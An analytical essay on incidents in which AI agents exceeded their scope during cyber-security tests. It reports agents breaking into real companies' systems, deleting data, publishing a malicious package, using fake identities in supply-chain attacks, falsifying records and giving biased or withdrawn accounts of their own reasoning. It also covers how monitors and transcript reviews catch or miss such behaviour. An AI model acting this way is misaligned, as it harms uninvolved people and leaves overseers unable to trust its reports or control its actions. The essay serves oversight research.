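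The initial scan deserves as much attention as Claude's reading, because it set aside about 472 million transcripts. If one in every 100 million of those contained a severe case, Anthropic would have missed about five. Reading a random sample of the rejects would hardly help with anything so rare. Even if 10,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 140,000 cases among the rejects. A better test would be to add realistic transcripts of known misbehaviour before the scan, disguised in different ways, and count how many the whole process catches.

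The closest thing to published catch rates concerns other tools. Anthropic found in a test that the filter that blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the company's three main incidents. With only three cases, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 21% to 94%. Asking the agents to confess isn't a substitute for measuring catch rates, because when AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

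### Experiments that create the opportunity

An evaluator who can't find enough opportunities in old transcripts can create them. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, in a simulation that could not harm anyone, and published the results on 28 September 2026. The test grew out of the July incident. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the evaluators gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task and watched whether it would turn to software outside the scope.

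Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. Astra created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews of its code. After AISI tightened the instructions to limit the scope to local systems it named, Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet.

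These percentages count only completed attacks, so they leave out attempts that AISI would have counted in July. The two non-zero rates would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol, though that is only a guess from the arithmetic. If it is right, the intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so Astra was worse in this test, though the size of the difference is unclear.

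An obvious objection is that AISI built the test to provoke the behaviour. It switched off the classifiers, told the model that the ordinary routes had failed, and made a tempting alternative available. It is also somewhat unclear whether Astra had permission to attack. Astra often asked first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human contractor who got that reply would have some excuse for attacking, though not a good one. Separate rates for attacks with and without the reply would be more informative than a single figure.

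AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects it is being tested may attack because nobody would be hurt in a test, or hold back because its behaviour would be graded, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

The test is still useful for comparing models. Every model faced the same temptation, so a difference in their results is evidence about the models, whereas a difference between Anthropic's count and AISI's could have almost any cause. Provoking the behaviour also makes the research practical. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, an evaluator would need about 235,000 runs to expect ten break-ins, and many more to show that one model was twice as likely to break in as another.

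The comparison holds only for the situation tested, though. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model exceeds its scope, the ranking is reversed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Italian site noze, explains that OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident to see what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible, and that Sol's result is for a version without production safeguards.

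| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exceeds the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's result alone would lead a customer to think the problem was solved, while AISI's alone would suggest it had become more than four times worse. Perhaps OpenAI's training fixed the kind of failure the company had seen at Hugging Face but not related kinds. Astra may also recognise OpenAI's test more easily than AISI's. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere. Any claim that Astra is safer than Sol should name the test it is based on.

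To estimate a real-world rate from an experiment, we also need to know how often the situation arises. If one ordinary run in 10,000 put Astra in a position like the one in AISI's experiment, the 29.2% chance of an attack measured there would mean about three attacks per 100,000 runs. If one run in 100 did, there would be about 290. Only the companies that hold the logs of ordinary use can estimate how often the situation arises, by counting runs in which an agent was stuck, had a route to somebody else's system, and had no safeguard in the way. This count would be useful even if none of the agents had misbehaved.

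### What a report would need to give

For a rate that someone else could use, a developer or evaluator would have to publish:

- the number of runs in which the behaviour was possible, with their typical length
- the number of affected runs, with attempts and successes counted separately
- both numbers for each model version
- how many runs had internet access, and which safeguards were on
- the scope instructions, and how many runs had faulty or impossible tasks
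- how the searchers chose the transcripts, and how many they left out
- the search's catch rate and false-alarm rate on known cases
- whether agents in different runs could influence each other

AISI's account of its July incident comes closest to giving a base rate. It gives the settings, the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved, and a count of actions as well as runs. It reports that the prompt was faulty in "a number of runs" but doesn't give the number, which would help show how much of the 8.2% was due to AISI's own error.

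There may be no more data of this kind. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran all its tests on its newest cyber range without internet access. This was the right decision for people outside the test, but it means those runs can't show how often an agent would have attacked them. Evaluators will have to rely more on simulations, where the agent may detect that no real people are involved.

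## What unpublished transcripts hide, and what published ones can prove

An agent that attacks a simulated victim may know that nobody will get hurt. In July 2026 Anthropic explained attacks on real organisations in a similar way, saying its models had broken in because they thought they were still inside an exercise. Six weeks later it largely withdrew this explanation, mostly after studying the same transcripts in other ways. Because one company produced both accounts from nearly the same records, comparing them is a good way to see what a developer's summary can get wrong.

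### The July diagnosis

The table gives the incidents as Anthropic understood them in September. In July it did not yet know about the first.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by accident and could not abandon the task | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
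| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the target | Downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | It found credentials that gave it access to the real internet | Published a malicious package on PyPI and got into a security vendor's database | The session timed out |
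| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic found the last three incidents within a day of starting its search and published them a week later. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). The prompts had said there was no internet access, and Anthropic thought the models had therefore concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they reached was simulated. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

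This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 very well. By Anthropic's account in July, the model recognised in all four runs that the company's system was real, and it carried on. The explanation seemed to fit Mythos 5 better, but the July post also quoted that model's reasoning that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before it convinced itself otherwise. Readers could see that the model had doubts, but not whether this was an isolated thought or one of many in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

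Anthropic later blamed its overconfidence partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. AISI disclosed its own Mythos 5 incident just as quickly, on 4 August, a week after discovering it, but was more careful. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture".

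By the end of August, Anthropic had promised an in-depth analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The analysis of 9 September attributed the incidents to two failings in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic still thought proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but it no longer thought the lack of isolation explained them.

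### Reading the reasoning again

Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, but it now compared this with how fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified the tool results from the incident. Shown the results one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model had clearly done so during the incident. The model had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

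The gap is striking, but the comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies saw each result without the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Somebody who has been told they are in a simulation has good reason to take a realistic detail as part of the simulation.

The prompt can explain why Mythos 5 was wrong at first much better than why it was still wrong after more than a thousand actions. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure it was in a simulation, and each piece of evidence was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One piece would lower its confidence only to 96% (odds of 99 to 4), but four independent pieces would lower it to about 28% (99 to 256). The real pieces were not independent, because a faithful replica would reproduce many of them at once, so their combined effect would have been smaller.

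Some of those actions should have made it suspicious, whatever it believed about certificates and domain names. For example, it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address, which few exercises would require. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. At five points it noted that its next step would work either way, though Anthropic points out that it was not considering a harmful action at any of them.

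The internal research model ran tests and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about the question, but still got the answer wrong. In its written reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy shown the same evidence put the figure at 66%.

All of this depends on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Anthropic also used other models to classify most of the text and could not check every classification by hand.

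### Asking the model

Researchers also cut off the transcripts at various points and inserted a question, as though somebody had interrupted the test. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online.

Later the figure jumped back to around 40%, right after a compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier record with a summary to save space. A belief based on evidence should not change much when the record is summarised, so the jump is one of the better reasons to doubt that the model had a settled belief.

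Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plan in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

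Opus 4.7 answered very differently, describing its target as a real company 89% of the time and itself as authorised to access the system 75% of the time. When researchers asked exactly who had given it permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

These concessions are weaker evidence than they look, because a model may agree with a question that implies it has done something wrong. The internal research model admitted at least some bias every time, but in the exchange that Anthropic published, the user described the bias before asking about it. Anthropic found that how a question was phrased affected the answers, and worried that the answers were themselves biased.

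### Changing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to see how each model reacted to altered evidence, without needing the model to explain its actions. If a model attacked because it thought the target was fake, it should attack less often as the target looks more real.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
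| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
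| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | No change | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model | A made-up company name instead of the real one | It never stopped |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It always stopped |

The 5.5% figure weakens the July account the most. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the newest model decided to stop, but the replays suggest that this was luck. Someone with the complete transcript would have made the same mistake, because it records the one run in which the model stopped and doesn't show that it usually carried on.

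We can't tell from a low stopping rate how long the model would have continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if whatever made it carry on in one stretch also applied in the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

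For Opus 4.7, the replays suggest that the July post focused on the wrong belief. The model already thought the company was real, so more proof made no difference, but telling it that it lacked permission made a large difference. This is fairly good news for anyone who runs such tests, because writing down what is in scope is easier than building a perfect simulation.

The Mythos 5 result is harder to interpret. The model wrote that the target might be real, but that doesn't mean it was convinced, and it avoided the original route when the evidence was conclusive. It may have been indifferent to anything short of certainty, or it may have been very sure of what its prompt had told it. Anthropic leans towards the first reading, but one of its supporting results is weak. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact only from 10% to 17%,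 with wide, overlapping error bars.

Momentum may explain part of it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. A few steps of the model's own activity were often enough to override a clear instruction. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

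The replays kept everything the model had done up to the chosen point, so some of the misbehaviour in them may be the model continuing what it had started. Inserted text can also have effects of its own. With a neutral sentence added to its reasoning, the internal research model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% without it.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's last method was interpretability, an attempt to read a model's internal activity directly. One tool turns that activity into a short description in ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless.

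Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the tool can make things up. The second result also has an innocent explanation, since a model writing an argument for carrying on will produce internal activity that looks like building one, whether or not it is sincere. The case for the new diagnosis would be nearly as strong without this evidence. Anthropic puts the most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, which its researchers have the most experience interpreting, even though the written reasoning also misled one of its automated monitors.

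Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief. They found no sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, so "biased" is a safer description than "lying".

### What else changed between the two accounts

The September assessment also revised the account of what happened. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and reached a database, but not that it had deleted a user's account and taken chat histories. The damage from the PyPI package, however, now looks more limited. In July, Anthropic had identified only one of the 15 systems that ran the package as a security company's. By September, it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolation to check them.

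The fourth incident weakened the July explanation further. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise, and considered that they might belong to somebody else in only about 1% of its reasoning passages. But it had tried to quit as soon as its target became unreachable, and tried seven more times later, when a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from quitting. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four cases, though it has studied this one in less depth.

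The longer account initially got two details wrong. It said that PyPI had taken about 90 minutes to remove the package, and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. A day later Anthropic corrected these to less than an hour and a single system, close to what it had written in July. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that the September text does not name the partner that built the tests, which the July post had identified as Irregular.

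### What the public can read

| Records | Public | Reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | The transcript, with light redactions | – |
| Opus 4.7 and the internal research model | Short extracts | To protect the affected organisations |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Short extracts | No separate reason given |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face incident | Up to 30 extracts in the outside evaluators' report | OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information, including details of training |

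Other researchers have cited security, as the NYU team did with PromptLock's records. All of these reasons can be legitimate. Protecting a victim is the easiest to defend, but the need for it should pass with time, since the organisation can fix its systems and the names can be removed, whereas commercial secrecy can continue indefinitely. Anthropic has said it will work to release more transcripts when it can.

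Anthropic made a real concession by releasing the Mythos 5 transcript, because it is the record that makes the company's model look worst. So far it seems to have attracted little close reading in public. Outside commentary has mostly dealt with Anthropic's change of mind, and few people have time to work through 1,881 actions. Those who did could usefully check Anthropic's figures by doing their own count. Three cases out of 1,881 would be 0.2%, so the "1%" for evidence that the model recognised as real must refer to a smaller set of actions, which Anthropic does not make clear.

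Outside readers have made more use of the reasoning that AISI published from its own incident, and their accounts show how much a reader's impression depends on which passages are quoted. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the Mythos 5 agent at first ruled out one method because it would cause real harm. The agent later concluded that it was on the real GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and that "the consequences are genuine", but continued its attack. Someone who read only this account would probably conclude that the agent knew it was harming people.

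iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a similar passage but adds that the agent seems to have taken the developers themselves for part of the exercise. An agent can think that a website is real and the people on it are not, however unreasonable that is. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, left it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

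The published reasoning may not have been complete either. According to Obsolete, another AI model summarised the agent's reasoning, and at one point it apparently refused because the content was about deceiving people. If so, the record is missing the kind of reasoning an investigator would most want to read. OpenAI's agents falsified records, so even the list of actions can be unreliable.

### The October analyses

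On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of that incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls these a joint review, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's work as independent of AISI's.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

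This comparison is probably somewhat biased against Mythos 5. The other models had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had written, and researchers chose the transcript because Mythos 5 had attacked in it. In the September replays, which had the same problem, each of the three models was the worst, or close to the worst, on its own transcript. But this bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since Mythos 5 also did much worse than the others in Anthropic's simulated exercise, where every model started from scratch.

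The momentum effect appeared again in replays described in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the share of replays in which the model attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real.

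AISI's researchers rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other developers.

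The model acknowledged the harm when somebody asked about it, but Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that it almost never considered possible harm unprompted. The headline claim that it knew it was doing harm and did it anyway may therefore be too strong, because the question may have raised a consideration that had played no part in the model's decision. This hardly excuses the model, but it suggests a different remedy, such as making it stop and consider who might be affected before it acts.

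The two analyses seem to conflict on whether warnings reduce attacks. Anthropic's edit, which put a warning in the model's own notes, greatly reduced the number of attacks, whereas AISI found that stating plainly that the target was a real outsider did not reduce them at all. The difference may come from where the warning appeared or how far the attack had progressed. The model may also not have believed AISI's warning, which was false because AISI had simulated the target.

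They also disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement as being over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Replaying the same transcript more times won't settle this, because a model that recognises a test may also recognise a replay.

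### Reading and replaying

A good argument for publishing transcripts is that outsiders can then correct a developer. The Claude incidents do not illustrate this, because Anthropic corrected itself in the same post that announced the release of the key transcript. The closest thing to an outside correction came from AISI, which had its own transcripts and could also run the model.

The evidence here favours the view that transcripts can't settle motive. A reader could not have learned from the text of the research model's run that its decision to stop was rare, or that Opus 4.7 would have obeyed a note about permission. Even the replays only partly settled what Mythos 5 believed, and a reader with only the text would have had to rely on the model's own account, which misled Anthropic in July.

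But many important conclusions do not depend on motive. The text alone shows that Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had called real, and that Mythos 5 raised the right objection to its plan and then dropped the objection. A customer deciding whether to give an agent access to the internet could act on either fact. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had much less reason to turn to an operational explanation in July.

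METR should be able to do both kinds of work. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic staff share confidential information with it. Anthropic also said in July that the review would include access to the models. The initial term is eight weeks, compared with the six days the outside team had at OpenAI.

The public has the Mythos 5 transcript but not the model. The filters on Fable 5, the model's general-release version, would block a replay almost at once. In Anthropic's tests, they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript. Customers have had access to Opus 4.7, but nobody outside Anthropic can read its full transcripts. If Anthropic released one with the company's details removed, outsiders could try to check whether a clear statement of permission is enough to stop the attack, though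 the model's ordinary safeguards might limit the test.
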